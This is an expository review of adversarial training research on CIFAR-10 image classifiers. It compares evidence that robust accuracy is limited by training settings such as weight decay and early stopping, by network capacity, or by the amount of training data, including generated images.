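Uesato and colleagues gained about 3 points of robust accuracy by shortening the learning-rate schedule, without changing the network. Published results on CIFAR-10 differ in many such settings, which papers rarely highlight. If two networks differ in both width and training time, the gap between them can't be attributed to width alone. In 2020 two groups measured the effects of these neglected settings. Several had a larger effect than methods published as advances, and more than the 2.1 points that Mądry and colleagues gained by making their network ten times wider. On this view, the 45.8% robust accuracy reported in 2017 reflects poor training settings at least as much as a lack of capacity.

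### Robust overfitting

Most people train deep networks until the training loss stops falling, because accuracy on test images usually keeps improving or levels off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that PGD adversarial training doesn't follow this pattern. They repeated the 2017 experiment with a wide residual network (widening factor 10) and tracked its accuracy throughout training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and again after 150.

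Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% under a ten-step PGD attack, shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. By the end of the 200 epochs it had fallen 8.2 points to 48.6%, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. The full run therefore used about twice the computation needed to reach the peak and produced a less robust network.

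Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so a researcher who watched only that and the training loss would have seen no reason to stop training.

Rice and colleagues found the same decline on other datasets. Robust accuracy fell by 6.6 points on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and by 6.7 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet they continued training a published network against perturbations of up to 4/255, and its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to an average of 14.5% over the last five epochs, with large swings between epochs.

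Robust overfitting differs from the collapse of FGSM training, which researchers now call catastrophic overfitting. That collapse is visible even on the training images when the model is tested with a stronger attack. Robust overfitting appears only on test images, under the same attack used in training.

### The learning rate

Because the peak came right after the first drop in the learning rate, Rice and colleagues tried gentler schedules on a smaller network, a ResNet-18. One schedule lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs, one lowered it linearly, one followed a cosine curve, and one raised the rate before lowering it. These schedules gave smoother learning curves, but robust overfitting still set in, and none matched the peak that followed a single sharp drop.

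The size of the drop in learning rate mattered too. With the standard schedule, the ResNet-18 peaked at 53.3%. Dropping the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 raised the peak to 54.0%, while starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowered it to 49.0%. Changes to the learning rate schedule alone made a difference of 5 points, even when each network was measured at its peak.

Robust overfitting can start without a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training began at a rate of 0.01, it started before the rate had changed. So it seems to start once the rate is low enough. A plausible reason is that small updates let the network fit individual training images closely, a fit that large updates would keep disrupting, though these curves alone can't establish that.

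### Early stopping and the lead of TRADES

The obvious remedy is to keep the weights from when robust accuracy peaks. Choosing that checkpoint by test accuracy would be cheating, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and chose the ResNet-18 checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on those. It had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, only 0.2 points below the run's best checkpoint, so the peak was not just a product of selecting on the test set.

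Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES, almost 11 points above the 2017 figure, and the field took this as a substantial improvement in the algorithm. But their code lowered the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped one epoch later, close to peak robust accuracy, while the 2017 network trained for the full 200 epochs. Rice and colleagues ran both methods to the end and compared them near the peak and at the end, using their own ten-step attack.

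| Training method | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 84.1% |

Changing when a run stopped moved robust accuracy by 6 to 8 points, compared with less than 2 for changing the method, and which method did better depended on when they were compared. Early-stopped PGD training reached 57.7% under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly above their published result for TRADES. It also had higher clean accuracy than TRADES, so it had not simply traded clean accuracy for robustness.

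Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all of the recent gains from new algorithms. Their evidence is strong for TRADES but weaker for the field as a whole, because they compared PGD training mostly with published figures and did not retune every competing method.

### Other remedies for overfitting

Rice and colleagues tried several other methods for reducing overfitting on the ResNet-18, tuning the strength of each. Two penalise large weights, using either their absolute values (ℓ1) or their squares (ℓ2). Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The last method in the table adds 500,000 web images that an ordinary classifier had labelled.

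| Remedy | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% (chosen checkpoint) |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

(For the ℓ2 penalty, the paper gives the final accuracy as 44.8% in one place and 48.6% in another. Both are well below early stopping.)

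None of the first four remedies raised peak robust accuracy by more than half a point over early stopping, and none kept accuracy at its peak. When Rice and colleagues made a penalty strong enough to close the gap between training and test images, the network fitted both badly. Only the extra images clearly raised the peak. Even then, robust accuracy varied by almost 10 points late in training, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered. Later researchers turned to averaging the weights over many updates, and to generated images, which can make early stopping unnecessary.

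### Settings that nobody had matched

Early stopping doesn't account for everything. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) noticed that the PGD-trained network of Rice and colleagues scored higher than the 2017 one even at the end of training, without early stopping. Some of that gap may come from the attack, since Rice and colleagues used ten PGD steps and the 2017 figure comes from twenty. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, they listed the settings of 21 published methods, drawn from the papers and code.

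The 21 methods used very different training settings. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images and starting learning rates of 0.01 to 0.3. Only two methods used early stopping. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, was 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight. The value used in 2017 was 0.0002, and Pang and colleagues suspect that later papers simply copied it.

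They then changed one setting at a time. Their baseline was a WRN-34-10 trained for 110 epochs with batches of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005. They always kept the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD. The baseline had 86.07% clean accuracy, 56.60% under ten-step PGD and 52.19% under AutoAttack. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Change to the baseline | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
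|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | −0.20 | −7.15 | −5.76 |
| Batches of 512, same learning rate | +0.22 | −6.43 | – |
| Batches of 512, learning rate four times higher | +0.40 | −1.11 | – |
| Adam optimiser instead of SGD | −5.07 | −4.06 | −5.67 |
| Cutting the training attack short | +2.22 | −0.54 | −2.00 |
| Stored batch-normalisation averages during the attack | +1.31 | −0.56 | −0.26 |
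| Learning rate rising from zero over 10 epochs | +0.28 | −0.29 | −0.23 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | +0.02 | +0.71 | +0.81 |

Weight decay has the largest effect on robust accuracy but almost none on clean accuracy. All three weight decay values had appeared in published comparisons, so a method trained with the best value could beat an equally good method trained with the worst by 7 points.

The two batch-size rows show that the effect of batch size depends on the learning rate. With a fixed number of epochs, batches of 512 allow a quarter as many updates as batches of 128. If the learning rate stays the same, the network loses over 6 points, but raising the rate in proportion to the batch size recovers most of them. The Adam result may similarly understate how well Adam can perform, since Pang and colleagues report it at a single starting rate of 0.0001.

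Papers also differed in whether batch normalisation used stored averages or those of the current batch while PGD searched for a perturbation. Using stored averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on each of six architectures and changed robust accuracy by at most about half a point. Label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others, gave a small gain. Gradually increasing the learning rate or the perturbation size at the start of training made hardly any difference.

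Effects of a few tenths of a point could be chance. When Pang and colleagues trained a TRADES network five times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.10 points. In a second set of five runs with a slightly different $\varepsilon$, it was 0.24. The effects of weight decay, batch size and optimiser are much larger than this variation.

TRADES benefited too. Raising its weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 2.3 points under AutoAttack on a WRN-34-10 and 3.8 on a WRN-34-20. The second network reached 54.39%, which put it ahead of every published method without extra training data on the AutoAttack leaderboard of the time. The four methods that Pang and colleagues list just below it spanned 0.9 points, from 52.84% to 53.74%. So the whole order at the top of the leaderboard rested on differences smaller than the effect of one constant that most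 papers had copied from somewhere else. (With the settings matched, TRADES was also about 2 points more robust than plain PGD training, at a cost of about 2 points of clean accuracy.)

### Why weight decay might matter so much

Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary images lie, while robust accuracy also depends on how far they are from it. A setting that moves the boundary farther from images without changing which side they are on would therefore raise robust accuracy and leave clean accuracy unchanged, as in the table. Pang and colleagues plotted slices through the decision regions of their WRN-34-10 and found wider margins at the higher weight decay. The plots illustrate this explanation but do little to test it, because they cover only a few images.

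Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) had already worked out why small weights should produce wide margins in the simplest case, in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. Take a linear classifier with two classes, and let $d(x)$ be the distance of image $x$ from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, the loss on one image is

$$\zeta\big(\lVert w\rVert_2 \; y\,d(x)\big), \qquad \zeta(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}).$$

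Multiplying all the weights and the offset by the same number leaves the boundary where it is but changes the loss. Suppose an image lies on the correct side, at distance 1 from the boundary. If $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is 10, the loss is about 0.00005, and moving the boundary further away would barely reduce it. If $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is 1, the loss is 0.31, and moving the boundary to distance 2 would reduce it to 0.13. Weight decay keeps $\lVert w\rVert_2$ small, so images that are already classified correctly continue to affect where training places the boundary.

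Adversarial training changes a different part of the same formula. An attacker who can move the image a distance $\varepsilon$ straight towards the boundary turns $y\,d(x)$ into $y\,d(x) - \varepsilon$. Galloway and colleagues describe this as shifting the data, whereas weight decay rescales the loss. The two methods can work together, which fits the finding that PGD training does better with the right amount of weight decay.

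The argument doesn't apply directly to the networks in this dispute, because Galloway and colleagues assumed a network without batch normalisation and wide residual networks have it. Batch normalisation cancels any rescaling of the weights that feed into it, so shrinking those weights can't directly soften the network's output. Smaller weights do make each update proportionally larger, much as a higher learning rate would, and robust overfitting sets in when the learning rate is low. Weight decay could be working partly by making updates larger, but this is a conjecture.

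Delaying overfitting explains at most part of the benefit of weight decay. Pang and colleagues saw that networks with low weight decay learned faster at first and overfitted earlier, so the team lowered the learning rate for these networks at epoch 40, before overfitting could begin. Clean accuracy then matched that of the network with a weight decay of 0.0005, but robust accuracy remained lower. Raising weight decay above 0.0005 also gains little. The ℓ2 penalties that Rice and colleagues tried started at 0.0005, and the one in their table raised the best checkpoint by only 0.3 points.

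### A network with 0.4% of the parameters

Two years before the other two papers, Galloway and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion. They regarded the advice to use larger networks as the start of an arms race, in which researchers use capacity to fit one kind of attack and the network becomes fragile to others. They instead trained a four-layer network without batch normalisation. It had about 185,000 parameters, 0.4% as many as the wide network of Mądry and colleagues. Weight decay was central to the design, but they also trained the network on seven-step PGD examples for 200 epochs, after 50 epochs of ordinary training.

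The small network was less accurate than the wide one against PGD at the usual limit of $\varepsilon = 8$ and at every other limit up to about 40. It was ahead beyond 40, but that lead has little practical meaning because its accuracy had already fallen to about 15% at $\varepsilon = 16$, with or without weight decay, and guessing gives 10%.

The small network did better than the wide one when only some pixel values changed but could change by any amount. Galloway and colleagues swapped pixel values at random within each image. The small network was more accurate once they had swapped more than about 11% of the values, and at 26% its accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 31.7% for the wide network. However, random swapping tests resistance to noise and doesn't search for the worst-case changes that robust accuracy is meant to measure.

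They also tried a deliberate attack of this kind, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which picks the most influential pixel values and sets them to their maximum. On ten images, each with nine target classes, changing up to 1% of the values succeeded in 20% of attempts on the small network and 33% on the wide one. On a hundred images the rates were 26.9% and 28.4%, so most of the small network's advantage disappeared. With a 5% limit, again on ten images, the attack succeeded almost nine times in ten on both networks.

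Pang and colleagues found weight decay to be the most influential setting they tested, which supports the emphasis on it. The claim for small networks has not held up at $\varepsilon = 8$, where the small network never matched the wide one. Galloway and colleagues expected this, because the wide network uses its capacity to defend against exactly that attack. They were arguing against judging robustness by one threat model, and a researcher who accepts that threat model can accept their results and still want a large network.

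### Proposed causes of robust overfitting

Early stopping avoids robust overfitting but doesn't explain it, and researchers were still proposing explanations in 2025 and 2026. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck". Early in training, such a feature lowers the loss because it rules out the other eight classes. Later, when the loss is already small, the probability that wheels add to "truck" makes up a noticeable part of the remaining loss on a photograph of a car. The network then relies less on wheels and more on something that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. It fits the training images better, but it has less other evidence to use when an attacker disturbs the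 roof.

To check this, they measured which internal features raised each class's score on attacked test images, and how much these features overlapped between classes. In a ResNet-18, the overlap grew until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and then shrank. They also trained with knowledge distillation, in which a second network supplies "soft" labels that can give some probability to "truck" for a picture of a car. With distillation, neither the overlap nor robust accuracy fell much after the peak. Both results fit the explanation. But soft labels also discourage overconfident predictions in general, so they may prevent overfitting for some other reason and preserve the shared features as a side effect.

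*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows individual test images that the network classified correctly under attack when its robust accuracy peaked, but not at the end of training. The network still classifies these images correctly without an attack, so the paper infers that it has kept the useful features but has also memorised noise from its training images, which an attacker can exploit. In Wei and colleagues' account, the network instead discards useful features. Either process would leave clean accuracy high while robust accuracy falls, so the accuracy curves don't show which one occurs.

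A third explanation bears directly on capacity. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe a classifier that does the following:

- inside the box of allowed perturbations around each training image, it returns that image's label;
- everywhere else, it behaves like an ordinary classifier with no robustness.

Such a classifier is perfectly robust on the training images and accurate on clean test images but easy to fool on attacked test images, just like the overfitted network. Li and Li prove that, given an ordinary classifier of moderate size and classes far enough apart that boxes from different classes don't overlap, it needs only about $N \times D$ extra parameters for $N$ training images with $D$ values each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For some data distributions, the number of parameters needed to be robust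 on new images as well grows exponentially with $D$. Training may therefore produce memorised boxes because the network is too small to be robust on new images.

For CIFAR-10, $N \times D$ is about 154 million. The 2017 network fits its perturbed training images with roughly 46 million parameters, so real networks must need fewer parameters than storing each box separately would take. The exponential requirement is also a worst case, and nobody knows whether photographs come close to it. Still, the proof shows that robust overfitting and a shortage of capacity can occur together, because a network may have enough capacity to memorise its training images but too little to be robust on new ones.

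Newer training methods have not made early stopping obsolete. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests the Muon optimiser on networks that must withstand several kinds of perturbation at once. Muon reached 40 to 44% robust accuracy after 10 to 15 epochs, compared with 25 to 35% for SGD, but robust overfitting still appeared later in several runs. The paper recommends choosing the checkpoint by robust accuracy on held-out images, as Rice and colleagues did six years earlier. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a version of adversarial training that removes robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 by giving the attacker and the network separate objectives. Its last checkpoint is about as good as its best one, but its best one is only about as good as that of older methods.

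Robust overfitting accounts for the fall in accuracy on attacked test images from 56.8% to 48.6%, but it doesn't explain why a network stopped at the peak still misclassifies 43.2% of them.

### The capacity side's reply

A supporter of the capacity view can accept all of these measurements. Most of the comparisons above test different training recipes on a single network, so they show that the recipe matters but can't rule out an effect of size. Where Rice and colleagues and Pang and colleagues did vary the network, the larger one usually did better.

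Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks of depth 28 with a range of widths. All of them overfitted, and all did better with early stopping. But beyond a widening factor of 5, more width raised robust accuracy both at the peak and at the end of training. Going from a factor of 10 to 20, the largest their hardware could handle, raised the peak from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final figure from 48.6% to 51.2%. In one sense this is awkward for the capacity view, because the narrower network stopped at its peak beats the wider one trained to the end by 5.6 points. It's also awkward for the idea that robust overfitting is a sign that networks are too large, because longer training and greater width both let a network fit its training images more closely, but only longer training lowered robust accuracy.

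The baseline networks of Pang and colleagues show a bigger difference. With the same recipe, their ResNet-18 had 82.52% clean accuracy and 48.51% under AutoAttack, while their WRN-34-10 had 86.07% and 52.19%. The larger network was more than 3.5 points better on both measures. Because the networks also differ in design, the gain can't all be attributed to capacity, but none of it comes from a difference in training settings.

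Pang and colleagues also trained a WRN-34-20, which has about four times as many parameters as the WRN-34-10, at all three values of weight decay.

| Weight decay | WRN-34-10, ten-step PGD | WRN-34-20, ten-step PGD | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 49.45% | 49.74% | 46.43% | 47.58% |
| 0.0002 | 52.08% | 51.39% | 48.72% | 49.03% |
| 0.0005 | 56.60% | 57.57% | 52.19% | 53.26% |

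Moving down a column of the table gains 6 to 8 points, while moving to the wider network gains about 1 at best. These numbers are the strongest support for the view that training details matter more. But a researcher can correct a bad weight decay only once, and the correction helps the wider network as much as the narrower one. The table doesn't show at what size the gains from a larger network stop.

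In the middle row, doubling the width lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.7 points with the weight decay that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017, but raised it by 1.0 point with the better value. A researcher on either side of the dispute who tested width at only one of these settings could have reported a gain or a loss, depending on the setting.

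## The case that training data is the limit

The wide network of 2017 classified nearly every PGD-perturbed training image correctly but got more than half of the perturbed test images wrong. Supporters of a third view conclude that the network was large enough and the training set was too small. Fifty thousand images are enough to train a network to recognize trucks, but perhaps too few to keep its decision boundary far enough from new images of trucks that small perturbations don't cross it.

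### Two clouds of points

Schmidt and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. It has two equally common classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each example is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector with norm $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has size 1, and $g$ is standard normal noise. The examples form two round clouds centred at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. The noise level $\sigma$ can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions the noise in each entry can be much larger than the signal.

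A simple learner takes $n$ labelled examples, flips the sign of the negative ones and averages them to get a list of weights $\hat w$. It then classifies a new $x$ by the sign of $\hat w^\top x$. Schmidt and colleagues proved three things about this problem:

- For ordinary classification, one example is enough for an error of at most 1%, with high probability.
- If an attacker may change every number by up to $\varepsilon$, the same learner achieves a robust error of at most 1% with about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, ignoring constants. (This holds for $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. Below that range, one example is enough.)
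- With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

A numerical example shows why an attack makes such a difference. Let $d$ be 10,000, let every entry of $\theta^*$ be +1 or −1, and let $\sigma$ be 5. After one training example, each weight is the correct ±1 plus noise of size 5. On a new positive example the noise mostly cancels, and the score is about 10,000, give or take 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. But an attacker who moves every number in the new example by 0.25 in the worst direction lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights, in which the noise doesn't cancel. This lowers the score by about 10,170, enough to fool the classifier more than half the time. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in each weight.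 The attacker can then subtract only about 5,400 from a score that varies by about 1,350, so the classifier is almost always right even under attack.

The number of examples required grows with $\sqrt d$, so the increase can be much larger than from one to four. Model capacity is not the cause, because a linear classifier with weights $\theta^*$ would be robust. The learner has too few examples to find those weights.

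### Why no algorithm can do better

The lower bound applies to any learner, including a neural network of any size. To prove it, Schmidt and colleagues draw the entries of $\theta^*$ at random from a standard normal distribution. After seeing $n$ examples, the learner has a best estimate $\bar z$ of $\theta^*$. As far as the learner can tell, a new positive example comes from a round cloud centred at $\bar z$, and a new negative one from an equally wide cloud centred at $-\bar z$.

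If no entry of $\bar z$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both clouds are then centred at zero, and nothing in an attacked example reveals its class. Any classifier will be wrong half the time. The expected robust error is therefore at least

$$\frac12\,\Pr_{v\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\lVert v\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon\right],$$

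where $\lVert v\rVert_\infty$ is the largest entry of $v$ in absolute value. The square root is small when $n$ is small, because a few noisy examples justify only a cautious estimate. The largest of $d$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$, so the attack works as long as $n$ is below roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\log d)$. With $\sigma^2$ proportional to $\sqrt d$, this gives the bound in the list above.

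Schmidt and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the right architecture removes the need for extra data. Every number in an example is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1 and becomes robust after a single example. Adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

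### What carries over to CIFAR-10

The formula can't be used to calculate how many photographs would be enough, because photographs don't form two round clusters of data points and the theorems leave their constants unspecified.

Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network that fitted the perturbed CIFAR-10 training set completely but reached only 47% accuracy on perturbed test images. They also trained networks on subsets of three datasets, keeping the best result from several network sizes and training settings. The networks needed far more training images to reach a given accuracy on perturbed images than on clean ones. This was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The CIFAR-10 results were harder to interpret because no method at the time achieved 50% robust accuracy.

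The failures on CIFAR-10 also differ from the one in the proof, where the attacker uses a single perturbation per class and doesn't need access to the classifier. In the 2017 tests, the wide network was much more accurate on PGD images made against an independently trained copy than on images made against itself. So a good part of the damage came from weaknesses specific to one trained network.

### Half a million unlabelled photographs

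The obvious experiment is to train on more images, but labelling them is expensive. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that the additional examples don't need labels in the two-cloud problem. A learner with just enough labelled examples for ordinary classification can guess the labels of the rest. Wrong guesses weaken the signal in the average but don't change its direction, and the noise keeps shrinking as examples are added. Uesato and colleagues and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) independently reached similar conclusions.

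For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues turned the idea into this procedure:

1. Start from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from search engines, of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Remove anything close to a CIFAR-10 test image, which leaves about 66 million pictures.
2. Train a WRN-28-10 to sort pictures into eleven classes: the ten of CIFAR-10 and "none of these". For the eleventh class, use a million random pictures from the collection whose search keywords don't occur in CIFAR-10.
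3. For each of the ten classes, keep the 50,000 pictures that this network assigns to it most confidently, 500,000 in all.
4. Train a second WRN-28-10 in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 alone and let it label the 500,000 pictures. It is 96.0% accurate on test images. It has no robustness, but it doesn't need any, since it sees only unperturbed pictures. Its guesses are called pseudo-labels.
5. Train a third WRN-28-10 with TRADES on both sets. Each batch has 128 original and 128 pseudo-labelled images, so an extra image counts a tenth as much as an original one.

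Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal. The table gives the results under a PGD attack with 40 steps and five restarts, which Carmon and colleagues tuned against their own network.

| WRN-28-10 trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under tuned PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, settings of Carmon and colleagues | 85.8% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10, settings of Zhang and colleagues, early stopping | 84.5% | 54.1% |
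| CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |

With the extra images, robust accuracy was 8.4 points higher and clean accuracy 5.2 points higher than for the better of the two networks trained without them. The settings in the first row led to robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 alone but worked well with the extra images, so the best settings depend on the amount of data.

In ordinary training, the same 500,000 images raised accuracy only from 96.0% to 96.4%. That small gain is what we would expect if CIFAR-10 is nearly large enough for clean classification but far too small for robust classification. Carmon and colleagues also replaced the selected pictures with random ones from the collection, few of which show anything from the ten classes. The gain in robust accuracy almost disappeared, so it can't come merely from having more images. On SVHN, with a smaller perturbation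 limit of 4/255, adding 531,000 images without their labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and restoring the true labels added only 0.4 points.

The first 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain of the full 500,000. Carmon and colleagues were reluctant to extrapolate, because they hadn't retuned the training for each amount and suspected that more data would also need longer training and larger networks. Gowal and colleagues found in 2020 that training worked better when the extra images made up slightly more than half of each batch, and that as their share shrank, robust accuracy fell back to its level without them.

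### Images made from the training set itself

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew the dataset because it contained offensive pictures. Researchers soon found a substitute in images from a generative model, a network that produces new pictures resembling those it was trained on. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier partly on such images. Together with data augmentation and weight averaging, this gave 64.20% robust accuracy with no outside images.

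Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, examined why this works. They sampled a million images from a generator, labelled them with an ordinary classifier and mixed them with the original 50,000. They began with a very crude generator, a normal distribution fitted to the pixel values of each class. Its images are coloured blurs, but adding them to training batches that were 80% real images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 0.93 points. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.39 points across ten runs without extra images, so the effect is probably real but small.

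They then compared four proper generators. FID is a standard measure of image quality that compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The next column gives the share of test images that were the closest match to at least one generated image, which is a rough measure of variety.

| Source of the extra million images | FID | Test images matched | Robust accuracy, WRN-28-10 |
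|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% |
| Normal distribution per class | 117.62 | 12.24% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 33.76% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 39.06% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 48.29% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 49.10% | 60.73% |

The best source of generated images was DDPM, an early diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. StyleGAN2 had a better FID but gave a less robust classifier. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to slightly less variety and some memorised training images, though the difference in variety looks small for a 2.6-point gap in robustness. A lack of variety may also explain why ordinary augmentation does so little for robustness. When Gowal and colleagues blended pairs of training images with mixup, 90% of the blends were closer to a training image than to any test image or other blend.

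Networks of three sizes were trained with DDPM images. The runs with 100 million images were also five times longer than those with 1 million.

| Network | CIFAR-10 only | Plus 1 million | Plus 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | – | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

With generated images, the small ResNet-18 beat a WRN-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone, which counts against the view that size is the main obstacle. But the largest network led the smallest by 6.5 points without generated images and by 7.6 with them, so the extra data did not make size less useful.

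### Better generators, more images, longer training

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether recent improvements in diffusion models would benefit classifiers. Wang and colleagues kept almost all of Rebuffi and colleagues' pipeline but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, also trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. Their version generates images of a requested class, so each image comes with a label. For the runs with 1 million images, they generated 5 million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They did not filter the larger sets.

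An epoch was always 50,000 images, so runs with the same batch size and number of epochs took the same number of updates, with or without generated images. In runs that used generated images, they made up 70 to 80% of each epoch, regardless of how many were available.

**Generator quality.** Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on a million generated images for 800 epochs with a batch size of 1,024, and it reached 63.96% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Rebuffi and colleagues had reached 60.73% with the same network and the same three settings. Some smaller settings differed, so the generator may not account for the whole 3.2-point gain. Varying the number of steps EDM takes to remove noise isolates the generator's effect better. Going from 20 steps to 5 worsened its FID from 1.8 to 35.5 and lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 57.78%. With 10 steps, the FID was 2.5 and robust accuracy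 was already 62.81%. Images generated without specifying a class had a slightly worse FID and lowered robust accuracy by about one point.

**Number of images.** The next table shows results for a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with a batch size of 512. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images.

| Generated images | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
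|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network lost 9 points of robust accuracy after its peak. With 500,000 or more, robust overfitting disappeared and the best checkpoint came almost at the end of training, so early stopping no longer mattered. Using 500,000 images was also enough to achieve 8.4 points of the 10.2-point gain in peak robust accuracy.

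**Training length.** Wang and colleagues then trained a WRN-28-10 on 20 million generated images, with a batch size of 2,048, for different numbers of epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400, so short runs underfit. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%.

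The preferred batch size also changed. Pang and colleagues had found that 128 worked best on CIFAR-10 alone, but with 5 million generated images, raising it to 2,048 added 1.6 points.

**Network size.** These are the main results for both networks:

| Network | Generated images | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
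| WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 2,048 | 1,600 | 92.27% | 67.17% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,048 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WRN-70-16 | 5 million | 512 | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 1,024 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Wang and colleagues trained the network in the first row five times, and its accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so most of the differences between rows are far larger than chance would produce. The network in the last row was the first adversarially trained one to exceed 90% clean and 70% robust accuracy without outside images. It also beat every earlier RobustBench entry that used outside images, the best of which had 66.58% robust accuracy.

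### Where the information comes from

Generated images raised robust accuracy above 70%, which is a problem for the strictest form of the data view. Training the generator and then the classifier amounts to one learning algorithm that turns 50,000 photographs into a classifier, and the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every such algorithm. If CIFAR-10 were like the two-cloud problem with too few examples, no generator trained on it could help. The 50,000 photographs must therefore have been enough to reach that accuracy.

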